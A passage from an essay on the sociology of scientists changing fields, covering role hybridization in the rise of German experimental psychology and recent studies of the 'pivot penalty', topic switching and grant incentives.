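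People who move into a more prestigious field get the least credit for the knowledge and skills they bring. The philosopher David Hull knew the theory of biological classification well and hoped to solve problems in it. He remained a philosopher and ended up contributing more to the study of how scientists work than to any dispute over classification. He was aware that most scientists consider philosophers' work on the scientists' own field superfluous. Elaine Morgan, a Welsh television dramatist, argued in popular books that human ancestors had gone through an aquatic phase. The zoologist Alister Hardy had had the same idea thirty years earlier but hesitated to publish it for fear of harming his career. Morgan said that she had no high academic position to lose, which left her free to publish. Her books won a large audience but had only slight influence on evolutionary biology.

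Someone moving to a more prestigious field can instead adopt its methods. An eminent professor of economics told Fourcade, "If you don't follow certain rules, you are not an economist." Some political scientists adopted such rules through rational choice theory, which explains politics by the choices of self-interested individuals. Economists' citations to political science then recovered modestly from their low point in the 1970s. Becoming more like economists may have won political scientists this attention, but the timing alone can't prove it.

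### Do outsiders innovate more?

Many historians and sociologists have argued that scientists who change fields contribute more, not less, despite what they give up. In 1667 Thomas Sprat, the historian of the Royal Society, connected inventiveness with being an outsider to a trade. Ben-David argued in 1960 that major innovations in medicine had come from people at its edges. One of his main examples was bacteriology, which the chemist Louis Pasteur helped to found. Merton was more cautious and objected to a strict division between insiders and outsiders, because the same person can be an insider in some respects and an outsider in others.

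The case studies in Harman and Dietrich's book suggest several advantages that outsiders might have. They bring tools that insiders lack, as Goad did. They draw analogies, as Pasteur did between fermentation and infectious disease. They may also be unaware of obstacles that would have discouraged an expert, as one contributor suggests Jacob was when he began working on the mouse.

However, the editors chose most of their nineteen subjects because they had succeeded, so the book cannot show how often outsiders fail. Judging whether outsiders are unusually inventive also requires knowing their share of a field's researchers, which a collection of successful cases does not provide. Outsiders who made 30 of a field's 100 most important discoveries would be unusually inventive if they were 10 per cent of its researchers, but unusually uninventive if they were 50 per cent.

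Many of the nineteen outsiders also had closer ties to biology than they seem to. The book presents Robert MacArthur as an outsider from mathematics, but he had a doctorate in ecology and his father was a geneticist. Schrödinger was an authority on the physiology of colour vision, and Norbert Wiener had studied biology before mathematics. Several relied on insiders for their best-known work. If so many of the outsiders already knew some biology, the cases may show the value of knowing two fields rather than of coming from outside.

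Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh avoided the selection problem in a 1983 study of X-ray astronomy. They sorted the scientists who had worked in the area by signs of marginality, such as youth or having come from another specialty, and found no consistent tendency for the marginal ones to produce more of the important innovations. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton disputed their reading of the data the following year. One specialty is too little evidence to settle the question, and X-ray astronomy was so new that nearly everyone in it had come from somewhere else.

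Newcomers from very distant fields probably can't contribute much. Jacobs notes in *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos* that some ideas are too distant from one another to connect, and that many advances require deeper work in one field.

### Prestige or money?

Highly ranked fields tend to pay well and have more jobs, so apparent effects of prestige may come from money. Jacobs recalls a 1969 essay in which Raymond Mack observed, with some embarrassment, that social scientists go where the funding is. Sociologists took up medicine and poverty when money became available to study them, and that shift can be explained without a theory of status.

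The history of economists' citations raises the same doubt. Citations to mathematics in leading economics journals peaked in the mid-1970s and have almost disappeared since, although mathematics has hardly become less respectable. Citations to finance have kept rising. Over the same period business schools hired economists in large numbers, and authors based in them went from 3 per cent of those in the *American Economic Review* in the 1950s to 18 per cent in the 2000s. Economists' attention seems to have followed their employers' interests. But business schools had once struggled for academic respectability and hired scholars with established reputations to gain it, so prestige and employment were both at work in these appointments.

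A cleaner test would be a move in which pay stays the same. Economists who study the family or political institutions come close, since they can do so from an economics department on an economist's salary. Money therefore explains their choice of subject poorly, and the prospect of fewer rivals with the same techniques explains it better. This doesn't show that prestige attracted them, since they may just find the subject interesting.

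Bourdieu would reject the demand to separate these motives. He thought every scientific choice is both intellectual and strategic, and that scientists usually follow a trained sense of their chances rather than calculating them. This is plausible as psychology, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Bourdieu can explain a move to a less prestigious field by its weaker competition, and a move to a more prestigious one by the ambition that comes with capital. To predict anything, the theory needs an estimate of the scientist's chances in both fields before the move, and neither of Bourdieu's accounts provides one.

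### Attention and acceptance

High standing gets a newcomer a hearing. When John von Neumann, one of the most famous mathematicians of his time, proposed a theory of self-reproducing machines, biologists responded. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote to ask which parts of a cell corresponded to the parts of the model. Von Neumann had no answer because he had not built the model to match real cells, and Lederberg found the exchange frustrating. Linus Pauling had two Nobel prizes when he took up vitamin C, but he still had to create his own institute to pursue the work.

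Citation counts don't distinguish between these outcomes, because citing a paper to reject it also adds to the total. Fourcade and colleagues suspect that sociologists often cite economists critically, so the citation figures they report show that sociologists pay attention to economists, but not how many agree with them.

A better sign of acceptance is that researchers in the host field use the newcomer's methods for their own purposes. Fisher met fierce opposition, but biologists of every kind now use his statistical tools. Nicolas Rashevsky, who tried to turn biology into a mathematical science at the University of Chicago, had the support of the Rockefeller Foundation, but biologists found his work too mathematical, while physicists and mathematicians found it too biological. The university moved him from psychology to physiology and back, and he eventually started his own journal.

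## How experimental psychology arose from physiologists in philosophy chairs

Experimental psychology is the study of perception, memory and other mental processes by controlled experiment. Between the 1870s and 1913, its German practitioners acquired laboratories, journals, students and philosophy professorships. Unlike Rashevsky, who never found a settled home for his mathematical biology, they became a recognised part of philosophy, at least for a generation. Sociologists have used their success to argue about how new disciplines begin.

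Most psychologists used to learn a different explanation, from *A History of Experimental Psychology* (1929, revised 1950) by the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring. *The History of Psychology* (Hilgard, Leary and McGuire, 1991) cites a survey published in 1962, in which 75 per cent of the undergraduate programmes with a course on the history of psychology used Boring's book as the main text. Boring told the story largely through the lives of great psychologists, but also credited the *Zeitgeist*, or spirit of the times. Neither explains why psychology grew in Germany before other countries. Britain and France also had great scientists, and educated people in London and Paris read much the same physiology and philosophy as those in Leipzig.

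### A job that others could hold

Ben-David and Collins (1966) argue in *Social factors in the origins of a new science* that the ideas behind a new discipline are usually available for a long time and in several places. They argue that these ideas lead to lasting growth only where people see them as a way into a new occupation as well as an interesting subject.

An occupation in this sense is a role, a recognised position with its own tasks, standards and colleagues, such as professor of physiology or professor of philosophy. Someone who moves from one role to another can drop the old habits and become an ordinary member of the new profession. If the old role had higher standing, though, this means losing status, and they may prefer to apply the old methods to the new subject. Ben-David and Collins called this second option role hybridization.

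Ben-David and Collins distinguished role hybridization from merely mixing ideas. A physiologist who writes a book on the philosophy of perception and then returns to physiology has mixed ideas, but even a brilliant book doesn't create a new kind of job. If he holds a philosophy chair, runs a laboratory and teaches students to do both kinds of work, he has created a job that others can hold after him.

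Ben-David and Collins sorted the early psychologists by who had taught them and whom they trained. Forerunners worked on psychological questions but trained no psychologists. Founders had no psychologist as a teacher but trained students who became psychologists. Followers learned the subject from a psychologist. For Germany, they drew a family tree of teachers and students, arranged by the decade in which each qualified to lecture, from the 1850s to the 1900s. The tree shows where a line of teachers and students began and how far it spread. But the sorting cannot explain why some people became founders and others remained forerunners, because founders are defined by having students who became psychologists.

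For that, they offered a causal account with four steps:

1. Physiology has few openings left for its young researchers.
2. Philosophy has more openings for each candidate, so a physiologist has a better chance there.
3. Philosophy has lower scientific standing than physiology, so the migrant does not want to become a philosopher of the ordinary kind.
4. He therefore keeps the experimental method, applies it to the mind, which had been a subject for philosophers, and trains students to do the same.

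Neither the second step nor the third is enough without the other. If philosophy had offered both better jobs and higher standing, a physiologist would have had good reason to adopt its ways completely. If it had offered lower standing and no better jobs, he would have stayed where he was. Both fields must also offer academic careers, because a gentleman who studies the mind at his own expense has no post to gain or lose.

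### Wilhelm Wundt

Wilhelm Wundt (1832–1920) fits these steps closely. He studied medicine at Tübingen and Heidelberg and briefly did physiological research in Berlin. From 1858 to 1864 he worked in Heidelberg as an assistant to Hermann von Helmholtz, one of the most famous physiologists of the century. He then taught anthropology and medical psychology for ten years. In 1873 he published a textbook of physiological psychology, *Grundzüge der physiologischen Psychologie*, which went through six editions by 1911. He became professor of "inductive philosophy" at Zurich in 1874, and a year later he moved to a chair of philosophy in Leipzig, which he held until he retired in 1917.

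Wundt opened a psychological laboratory in Leipzig in 1879 and founded a journal, *Philosophische Studien*, in 1883. *Psychologism* (Kusch 1995), a study of how German philosophers fought over the new psychology, quotes Wundt's description of how the laboratory worked. On the opening day of each semester, Wundt announced the research topics to the assembled members, who then divided into groups. Each group had a leader, usually an older member who had helped with earlier projects. The group ran the experiments, collected the results and prepared them for publication. The records belonged to the institute even if nobody published them.

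This arrangement let one professor train many people at once, and the newest members learned from those a year or two ahead of them. Wundt supervised 186 dissertations at Leipzig. Visitors from Russia, Britain and the United States set up similar laboratories when they went home. Wundt's afternoon lectures had 630 attendees in 1912, when he was about eighty.

The dates raise one difficulty for the fourth step. Wundt worked out his programme for an experimental psychology while he was still Helmholtz's assistant, and in 1863, eleven years before his first philosophy chair, he published lectures on the human and animal mind. In the preface he wrote that philosophy was returning to experience and that psychology was gaining importance as a result. So he didn't turn to the mind to save his scientific standing among philosophers. His textbook may even have helped him get the chair. Ben-David and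 Collins can accept this, since they thought ideas usually come well before the role. The chair added a place to train successors.

### Britain, France and the United States

To show that the career conditions mattered, Ben-David and Collins used Britain and France as comparison cases, since both had the ideas but not the conditions.

In Britain, Francis Galton measured differences in people's mental abilities, but he lived on private means and had no professorship to redefine and no stream of students who needed professorships. Alexander Bain, a professor in Aberdeen, published *The Senses and the Intellect* in 1855, well before Wundt's textbook, but he didn't start a laboratory. In France, Théodule Ribot and other prominent scholars were already established and could take up the new psychology without needing a new kind of post for themselves or their pupils. Both countries therefore produced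 notable psychological work but no steady supply of psychologists.

Americans adopted the role of experimental psychologist from Germany. By 1900 there were 43 psychological laboratories in the United States, and Wundt's students had founded 12 of them. In 1903 James McKeen Cattell, who had studied with Wundt, ranked the 50 most eminent American psychologists. Ten were mainly philosophers. Of the other 40, at least 13 had worked in Leipzig and 16 more had studied with one of Wundt's students. These Americans didn't need to start in physiology, because they could learn the new role from people who already held it and take it to universities that were willing to create posts.

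The contrast between countries supports the general idea that a subject needs jobs for the people who study it. It supports the four steps less well, because Germany differed from Britain and France in many other ways. German professors trained more research students in most sciences, for example, and American chemists also went to Germany for their doctorates. A country that was good at producing specialists of every kind might well have produced the first psychologists, whatever the state of physiology. One positive case and two negative ones are too few to show which difference was decisive.

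### Philosophers who learned to experiment

Critics first attacked the second step. In 1967 the historian Dorothy Ross argued that competition for posts in German philosophy was much stronger than Ben-David and Collins had assumed. She suggested that philosophers specialised in the new psychology partly because they faced so many rivals, and that competence in a distinct scientific specialty gave candidates an advantage.

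Ross explains the same result from nearly the opposite starting point. In Ben-David and Collins's account, physiologists left a crowded field for an open one, whereas in Ross's, philosophers in a crowded field picked up laboratory skills to stand out. We can distinguish the two accounts by checking whether the early psychologists trained in physiology, as the first implies, or in philosophy, as the second does.

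Kusch names Wundt, Franz Brentano, Carl Stumpf, Hermann Ebbinghaus, Georg Elias Müller and Oswald Külpe as the key figures in establishing psychology in German universities. Only Wundt had no formal education in philosophy. The other five had studied it from the start, so they did not need to migrate into the field. The historian Mitchell Ash, in *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980), therefore thinks it "most doubtful" that the theory applies to anyone except Wundt.

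The later figures on philosophy chairs also fit Ross's account better. Kusch reproduces a contemporary count of full professorships in philosophy at German universities, which rose from 39 in 1892 to 44 in 1913. That increase of about 0.6 per cent a year was far too small to absorb a growing number of candidates. But the count begins seventeen years after Wundt moved to Leipzig, so it is weak evidence about the market he entered. Philosophy may have been relatively open in 1874 and crowded by 1892.

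Ben-David and Collins defended their theory in a reply to Ross's comment. Ben-David kept it in *The Scientist's Role in Society* (1971), where he wrote that the German psychologists wanted to revolutionise philosophy and win academic recognition for their approach. Ash objects that he gave no evidence for the revolutionary aim. Kusch later supplied some evidence from Wundt, who explained that he had named his journal *Philosophische Studien* as a battle cry, to show that the new psychology claimed to be part of philosophy. But Wundt wrote this at least twenty years after founding the journal, and he may have remembered his motives as bolder than they were. His stated aim was also for psychology to belong to philosophy, which is different from wanting a new discipline.

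Even if Wundt was the only physiologist to become a philosophy professor, he had great influence on experimental psychology. By Kusch's count, ten experimental psychologists held full professorships of philosophy in Germany in 1913, and seven of them had studied with Wundt or one of his students. The first two steps may therefore describe how the most influential founder reached his position. They do not show that such moves regularly cause new disciplines, because one man's career could have turned out as it did for many reasons.

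Kusch accepts the corrections by Ross and Ash but keeps the idea of a hybrid role because people at the time used it themselves. The experimentalists claimed to be both philosophers and scientists, and their opponents attacked them for trying to be both. Whether a psychologist had come from physiology made no difference to this argument.

### Professorships without independence

Ben-David and Collins described Wundt's hybrid role as the start of psychology's "take-off into sustained growth". But the founding of his laboratory in 1879 did not make psychology an independent discipline in German universities, and Leipzig was slow to recognise even the laboratory. According to Ash, Wundt apparently said in a letter that the university recognised it only after Breslau had offered him a chair, though elsewhere he implied that the journal had led to the recognition. If the letter is right, Leipzig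 recognised the laboratory to keep Wundt, which did not commit the university to psychology as a subject.

The careers of Wundt's assistants show how few posts were available in the new role. Wundt counted seventeen assistants up to 1909. Five ended up teaching at Leipzig, four went abroad, and three obtained permanent positions at other German-speaking universities. The remaining five apparently did not go into psychology. Ash finds somewhat better outcomes among the thirteen scholars whom Ben-David and Collins list as having written their habilitation with Wundt. Six found positions elsewhere in Germany, six taught in Leipzig or abroad, and Hugo Münsterberg gave up a post in Freiburg for Harvard.

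Ash counts eleven psychologists who came out of Stumpf's large institute in Berlin during his 27 years there, or about two every five years. Friedrich Schumann, one of the assistants, served first Müller in Göttingen and then Stumpf for nearly twenty years, and for much of that time he needed a stipend on top of his salary. Wundt had left the competition for physiology chairs, but universities had no separate chairs of psychology, so his successors had to compete with historians of philosophy and logicians for the same few philosophy chairs.

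By the definition used here, German psychology before 1914 had some of the features of a lasting specialty. It trained its own members, and the number of German-language journals in general psychology rose from one in 1885 to twelve in 1915. But universities hired psychologists as philosophers, and no faculty had to replace a retiring experimentalist with another.

Kusch shows that the founders also disagreed about whether psychology should become independent of philosophy. Ebbinghaus thought that psychology had grown too large for anyone to combine with the rest of philosophy, and that it would remain subordinate until it had its own institutions. Külpe wanted experimental psychology to separate and a philosophical psychology to stay in philosophy. Wundt thought psychology was advanced enough to be a special science but insisted that it remain in philosophy departments. Stumpf saw no case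 for any separation, because he regarded psychology as the foundation that held the parts of philosophy together. The six also differed in how many experiments they ran, and two of them published nothing on the traditional topics of philosophy.

Ben-David and Collins expected people in a new role to take on a new identity and so form a new discipline. In Germany, several people in the new role did not want a separate discipline. As long as Wundt could teach and supervise as he liked in a philosophy chair, he gained little from leaving philosophy. If the other philosophers had accepted the new role, it could have continued indefinitely as a recognised way of being a philosopher.

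### Purifying the philosopher's role

Many philosophers opposed giving philosophy chairs to experimental psychologists. Kusch calls their response role purification, in which the receiving field tries to define itself so that the hybrids no longer belong. These opponents, whom Kusch calls pure philosophers after the usage of the time, disagreed with one another about most of philosophy, but they agreed that a philosopher and an experimental scientist were different kinds of scholar and that nobody should be appointed as both.

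The philosophers were anxious partly because they were losing chairs. Experimental psychologists held three of the 39 full professorships in philosophy in 1892, six of 42 in 1900 and ten of 44 in 1913. Everyone else held 36 in 1892 and 1900 but only 34 in 1913, although the total had grown by five. The count for 1913 is not quite reliable because it leaves out Wundt, who still held his chair. If he should be counted, the others held even fewer.

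In 1909 the philosopher Paul Hensel complained on the front page of the *Frankfurter Zeitung* that experimental psychologists were endangering the careers of young philosophy graduates. He also blamed Catholic philosophers, for whom some chairs were reserved. By then the philosophers felt crowded out, much as young physiologists may have forty years earlier.

The pure philosophers also had intellectual objections, which Kusch describes at length. Wilhelm Dilthey, who held a chair in Berlin, argued in 1894 that psychologists had copied the natural sciences by building mental life out of hypothetical elements, and that they had no way to choose between rival hypotheses. He thought people know their own mental life directly, and he wanted a psychology that would describe and analyse it. "Nature we explain, mental life we understand," he wrote. In 1893 he had helped to bring Stumpf, who was sympathetic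 to traditional philosophy, to Berlin as professor instead of Ebbinghaus or Wundt. He told a friend that he had prevented the complete "natural-scientific radicalisation of philosophy" there.

In 1911 Edmund Husserl compared experimental psychology to social statistics. Statisticians can collect valuable facts and find regularities in them, but they need a theory of society to understand what they have found. Husserl thought psychologists likewise needed a prior analysis of consciousness. It would come from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy he had founded to study the structure of conscious experience. Psychologists could still run experiments, but they would depend on phenomenologists to understand the results.

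"Psychologism" became the standard accusation in these debates. It usually meant treating questions of logic or knowledge as if they were questions about how people think. A laboratory psychologist has a claim to teach logic if logic describes how minds work, but not if it concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, whatever anyone thinks. Rudolf Eisler remarked in 1907 that almost every opponent of psychologism since Kant had been accused of it by someone more extreme.

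Kusch argues that this philosophical quarrel and the struggle over chairs were largely the same dispute. The number of texts that accused someone of psychologism peaked at about the time of the 1913 fight over appointments. This timing is good evidence that the struggle made the arguments more urgent, but not that it produced them, and certainly not that they were wrong. The mathematician Gottlob Frege attacked psychological accounts of logic in 1884 and 1893, when experimentalists held few chairs, and he had no philosophy post to protect. Philosophers mostly ignored him. Kusch thinks this was partly because of his tone and his isolation in Jena, and partly because many philosophers feared an invasion by mathematicians as much as one by psychologists. They eagerly took up similar arguments when Husserl, whom they regarded as a fellow philosopher, tied them to a complaint about experimental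 psychology.

The difference in status between the two fields was also less clear than the third step requires. Ben-David and Collins assume that physiology outranked philosophy, and the founders' confidence in experiment suggests that they thought so too. Pure philosophers disagreed. Wilhelm Windelband joked that a man now seemed qualified for a chair of philosophy once he had learned to press electric buttons methodically. Wundt summed up the attitude as a belief that experimenters were artisans, and that artisans did not belong among philosophers. The experimentalists had high standing as scientists, but their colleagues in philosophy departments gave them no credit for it.

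### The petition of 1913

The conflict peaked at the University of Marburg, then the home of an important school of Kant's followers. In 1908 the faculty created a junior professorship and tried to give it to an experimental psychologist. The Ministry of Education refused several times over the next three years, saying it had meant the post for philosophy. When Hermann Cohen, the head of the school, retired in 1912, the faculty put two experimental psychologists at the top of its list for his chair and appointed one of them, Erich Jaensch, that autumn. Cohen's colleague Paul Natorp protested in the *Frankfurter Zeitung* that philosophy had surrendered another chair to a special science.

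Natorp then joined Husserl, Windelband, Heinrich Rickert, Alois Riehl and Rudolf Eucken in drawing up a petition. They sent it, with 107 signatures from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, to every German-speaking university and ministry of education. The petitioners praised the progress of experimental psychology and said it now needed a scholar's full energy. They argued that because the field had no chairs of its own, universities were filling philosophy chairs with people who worked on little besides experimental psychology. They asked the authorities to support the field only through separate professorships, and to create a new philosophy chair wherever a psychologist already occupied one.

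The petition seemed to offer psychologists what Ebbinghaus had demanded, and Külpe had nearly reached the same conclusion in 1912. He wrote that nobody could do both philosophy and experimental psychology well, and suggested that experimental psychologists seek chairs in medical faculties. Wundt, then about eighty, disagreed. In a short book, *Die Psychologie im Kampf ums Dasein* ("Psychology struggling for survival"), he predicted that psychologists who left philosophy would become mere technicians and soon be out of work. He thought that separate institutes might suit Americans, but that German universities valued theory. He proposed that large universities have three philosophy chairs, one reserved for psychology, and that nobody qualify to lecture in psychology without a philosophical education.

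The petitioners and Wundt were arguing about the same limited set of chairs. Neither side could create new ones, and ministries were usually slow to do so. If the authorities had accepted the first half of the petition and ignored the second, psychologists would have lost access to the only chairs they had. A young experimentalist could reasonably prefer a chance at one of the 44 existing chairs to the promise of new ones.

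Karl Marbe, a former student of Wundt, attacked the petition with statistics. Among full professors of philosophy at German-speaking universities, he found, only 40.9 per cent had signed, so the petition represented a minority. He then compared the two groups over the previous ten years:

| Full professors | Had published on modern psychology | Had taught courses on psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 7 per cent | 25 per cent |
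| Did not sign | 51 per cent | 43 per cent |

Marbe concluded that the signatories were less competent to judge questions of psychology. He also claimed that Rickert had miscounted the signatures by one.

These figures are weaker evidence than Marbe wanted. The professors who had published on modern psychology included the experimental psychologists themselves, who were unlikely to sign a petition against their own appointments. Hensel made this point by asking whether anyone would expect cuneiform signatures on a petition by judges against appointing Assyriologists as judges. Moritz Geiger, a phenomenologist, said more bluntly that the experimentalists benefited from the existing arrangement.

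The psychologists' share of the chairs also weakens Marbe's claim about the majority. Psychologists held about 23 per cent of the German full professorships in 1913. If their share was similar in Austria and Switzerland, and hardly any of them signed, about 53 per cent of the other professors signed. Rickert said that some experimentalists had supported the petition, so the true figure may be a little lower. Philosophers without a personal stake in psychology were therefore roughly evenly divided, or slightly in favour of exclusion. Marbe's comparison does show that the people who wanted to remove the psychologists had seldom worked on psychology, as one would expect if they cared more about the identity of philosophy than about the quality of particular experiments.

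The two sides argued until the First World War without coming closer to agreement. Kusch attributes the end of the quarrel to the war and its aftermath. Open attacks on colleagues became unacceptable in wartime. Philosophers wrote in praise of the German cause while psychologists tested and trained soldiers, so the two groups had different work and different patrons. After the defeat, many educated Germans turned against science and systematic knowledge, and a philosophy built on experiments lost its appeal. The state and industry paid for new chairs of psychology, but only in the technical universities, which welcomed applied work. Psychologists who wanted to stay in philosophy departments tended to renounce the older experimental tradition and adopt the ideas of Dilthey and Husserl.

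### Which steps survive

The first two steps are plausible only for Wundt. After leaving Helmholtz, he worked for ten years before he obtained a chair, which was in philosophy. This fits a shortage of openings in physiology but doesn't establish that the shortage was why he moved to philosophy, and Ash points to work by the psychologist Kurt Danziger on other factors in Wundt's decision. Ross's explanation is better for the other founders. They were philosophers competing for jobs, and experimental skill set them apart from their rivals.

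The third step needs a change. The founders kept the experimental method because natural science had prestige in the wider university and among students, and someone trained in philosophy could use that prestige as easily as a physiologist could. The hybrid's original field mattered less than his ability to present himself as a scientist to ministries and as a philosopher to the faculty.

The fourth step is the strongest. Wundt and his colleagues combined the methods of one role with the subject of another, and they trained people who did the same. Laboratories multiplied where their students went. Britain and France had the ideas but no comparable line of trained successors. The claim that a subject grows when people can make a career of it therefore remains convincing, though three countries are too few to prove it.

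A new role leads to a new discipline only under conditions that Ben-David and Collins left out of their account. Either the receiving field has to tolerate the hybrids or someone else has to fund them. German philosophers tolerated them while they were few, but opposed them when they began to take chairs that other philosophers expected to fill. In the United States, the hybrids had less need to compete for existing posts, and psychologists there already had separate institutes by the time Wundt was arguing against separation. German psychologists got some chairs of their own only after the army, the state and industry had found uses for their work.

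## What it costs a scientist to change field

Most scientists who change field have to give up more than Wundt did when he took his experimental methods into philosophy. A protein chemist who takes up climate modelling still knows statistics, but she doesn't know which published results climate scientists quietly distrust, or which computing shortcuts are safe. She also loses many of the colleagues who used to send her drafts, warn her about dead ends and recommend students. Few of the people who now review her papers and grant applications can vouch for her earlier work.

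Economists and network scientists have tried to measure what scientists lose by changing field. The main difficulty is that scientists choose whether to move, and those who do may differ from those who stay.

### The pivot penalty

Ryan Hill and colleagues published *The pivot penalty in research* in *Nature* in 2025, using millions of scientific papers and patents. They measured how far each new paper was from the same researcher's recent work by comparing the journals that the papers cite. If a lists how often the recent papers cite each journal, and b does the same for the new paper, the distance is

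1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when the researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 when none of the journals overlap. Suppose there are only two journals, one in physics and one in biology. A physicist used to cite the physics journal three times for every citation to the biology journal, so a is (3, 1). The new paper reverses the proportions, so b is (1, 3). Then a · b is 6, |a| |b| is 10, and the distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The measure records a change in the literature a researcher uses, which often happens without a change of discipline.

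Hill and colleagues found that the impact of researchers' new work fell steeply the further they moved, a pattern they called the pivot penalty. It appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. Scientists who moved further also had more trouble getting their work published. Their papers made less use of the usual combinations of earlier knowledge, as one would expect if they didn't yet know which sources specialists read together. But referees may also distrust a paper with an unfamiliar reference list, so this finding doesn't show whether the penalty comes from lost expertise or from sceptical evaluators.

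In 2020, COVID-19 suddenly gave researchers in many fields a strong reason to work on one disease, which made it a useful test of the penalty for changing field. Papers on the pandemic drew a great deal of attention, but authors whose earlier work was far from the subject still tended to have less impact than authors whose earlier work was close to it. Urgent demand for research apparently did not make up for a lack of background.

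### Who chooses to move

Comparing scientists who change fields with those who stay can overstate what the movers lose, because some leave when their old work is going badly. Suppose that researchers who stay in a field average 30 citations per paper and those who leave average 18 afterwards. The difference is 12 citations, but if the leavers would have averaged only 20 by staying, they lost only 2 by moving. The comparison can also understate the loss. Some scientists try a new field, fail to publish anything and return, and their failed attempts don't appear in a study of published work.

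The pandemic, like the arrival of the Soviet mathematicians, was an outside event. This reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it, because researchers still chose whether to respond.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applicants to doctoral programmes and found a penalty for those who wanted to change discipline. Because these applicants had little expertise, reputation or network to lose, the penalty must come partly from something else, such as missing training in the new discipline or an evaluator's impression that the applicant doesn't fit.

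The penalty shrank by roughly three quarters when one of an applicant's recommenders had published in the target discipline. This suggests that a recommender known in the field can vouch for an outsider, much as Leonard Darwin did for Fisher. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, and applicants with such a letter may also have learned more about the subject.

The pivoting students who enrolled were less likely to graduate than others and no more likely to publish exceptional work. Their lower graduation rate suggests that the admissions committees' doubts had some basis, because committees that were simply prejudiced would have admitted only unusually strong outsiders, who should then have done better than their classmates. However, the rate could also be lower because departments gave newcomers no help with the background they were missing.

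### How often and how far scientists move

If moving far is costly, most scientists should make short moves. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, tested this on physicists who published in the American Physical Society's journals between 1976 and 2009. The journals label each paper with subject codes, which fall under 67 main topics. They took the 14,715 physicists with at least 16 papers and measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between the topics of each physicist's first eight papers and last eight.

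Most physicists had changed little, and the number who had moved a given distance fell exponentially as the distance grew. For example, if half as many people had moved 0.2 as had moved 0.1, a quarter as many would have moved 0.3. Very few changed topic completely.

Jia and colleagues then altered the publication records to find out what produced this pattern. When they replaced each subject with a random one, most physicists appeared to have moved far, so physicists must usually choose a next subject close to the last. When they kept the subjects but shuffled the order of the papers, large changes became much rarer. Physicists tend to build on what they studied recently and seldom return to where they began, so many short steps can take them far over a career.

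Large moves look rare partly because the data come from physics journals. A physicist who becomes a biologist and stops publishing in those journals either has too few papers to be included or appears only as a physicist. The study is therefore good evidence on movement within physics but weak evidence on how many people leave.

Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, measured how often physicists switch, using the same society's journals. They took the 3,420 authors with at least 50 papers, linked two papers by the same author if they shared at least one reference, and treated the resulting clusters of papers as topics. Most authors had only a few clusters, and for half of the authors the three largest contained more than 70 per cent of their papers. The study defined the switching probability as the chance that an author's next paper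 belonged to a different major topic from the last one.

That probability rose until about the twentieth year of a career and then fell. Over the past century, the number of topics per physicist barely changed, but later generations switched much more often because they worked on several topics at the same time. A physicist whose eight papers run AAAABBBB has switched once, while one whose papers run ABABABAB has switched seven times without leaving either topic. Most of the increase that Zeng and colleagues found seems to come from this kind of alternation, so it doesn't mean that scientists now change field more readily.

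The most productive physicists switched topics less than average in the first twelve years of their careers and more than average after that. Those with the most citations per paper switched less at every stage. Zeng and colleagues suggest that frequent switchers may be less visible as leaders of any one subject. These are correlations, and the main sample includes only physicists who published at least 50 papers. It therefore leaves out anyone who switched too often when young and failed to get their next job, although the results were similar for authors with at least 20 papers. Success may also cause the later switching, because a professor with a large laboratory can run several projects at once.

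Counting switches treats a move to a neighboring topic the same as a move to another science. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) measures both how often scientists switch and how far they go. As its title indicates, cautious explorers have more impact later. This fits the pivot penalty and suggests that the early warnings about switching may have partly reflected how far scientists moved.

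### The price of a new direction

Funders often want scientists to change topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also runs targeted competitions that each set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change direction.

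Myers combined data on how much money each competition offered, how similar its aims were to each scientist's earlier work, and whether the scientist applied. For example, one competition might be close to a scientist's work and offer $2 million, while another is further away and offers $3 million, with equally strong rivals in both. If such scientists apply to both equally often, the extra distance must deter them about as much as the extra $1 million attracts them. Many such comparisons can be used to estimate how much extra money it takes to offset a given distance. Myers also accounted for how each applicant's chances depend on who else applies.

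Myers's post *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) estimates that it takes roughly $4 million to get a scientist to move 30 per cent away from their earlier work, a common size of change in his data. None of the NIH's usual grants pays that much. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that it takes an extra $1 million a year, or a fourfold increase in funds, for a change of one standard deviation, which Myers described as qualitatively small. The two figures use different units, and the published abstract says only that a small change needs a substantial amount of money, so they are best treated as orders of magnitude.

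Similarity to a competition's topic mattered much more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The $4 million is what it takes to get scientists to move, which may be far more than it costs to retrain them. Some may refuse because they like their present work, and others because they expect the judges to prefer insiders. Selection does not distort this estimate as it does citation comparisons, because Myers set out to explain the choice to move.

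To find out whether winning a grant changed what scientists did, Myers compared NIH applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but had different chances of being funded. Their chances differed because NIH panels review applications by scientific subject, but the money comes from institutes that each cover certain diseases, and some institutes have tighter budgets than others. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the grant competition. Both effects faded after four to five years. Most recipients, it seems, took the money for a project and then went back to something like their old work.

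Targeted grants may still be worth the extra expense, since Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists. He knew of no grant meant only to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories, because funders almost always expect results. Fellowships for newcomers to AI alignment, discussed later, come closer to that purpose.

### When a leading scientist dies

The people already in a field may also keep newcomers out. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happens to small areas of the life sciences when a leading figure dies.

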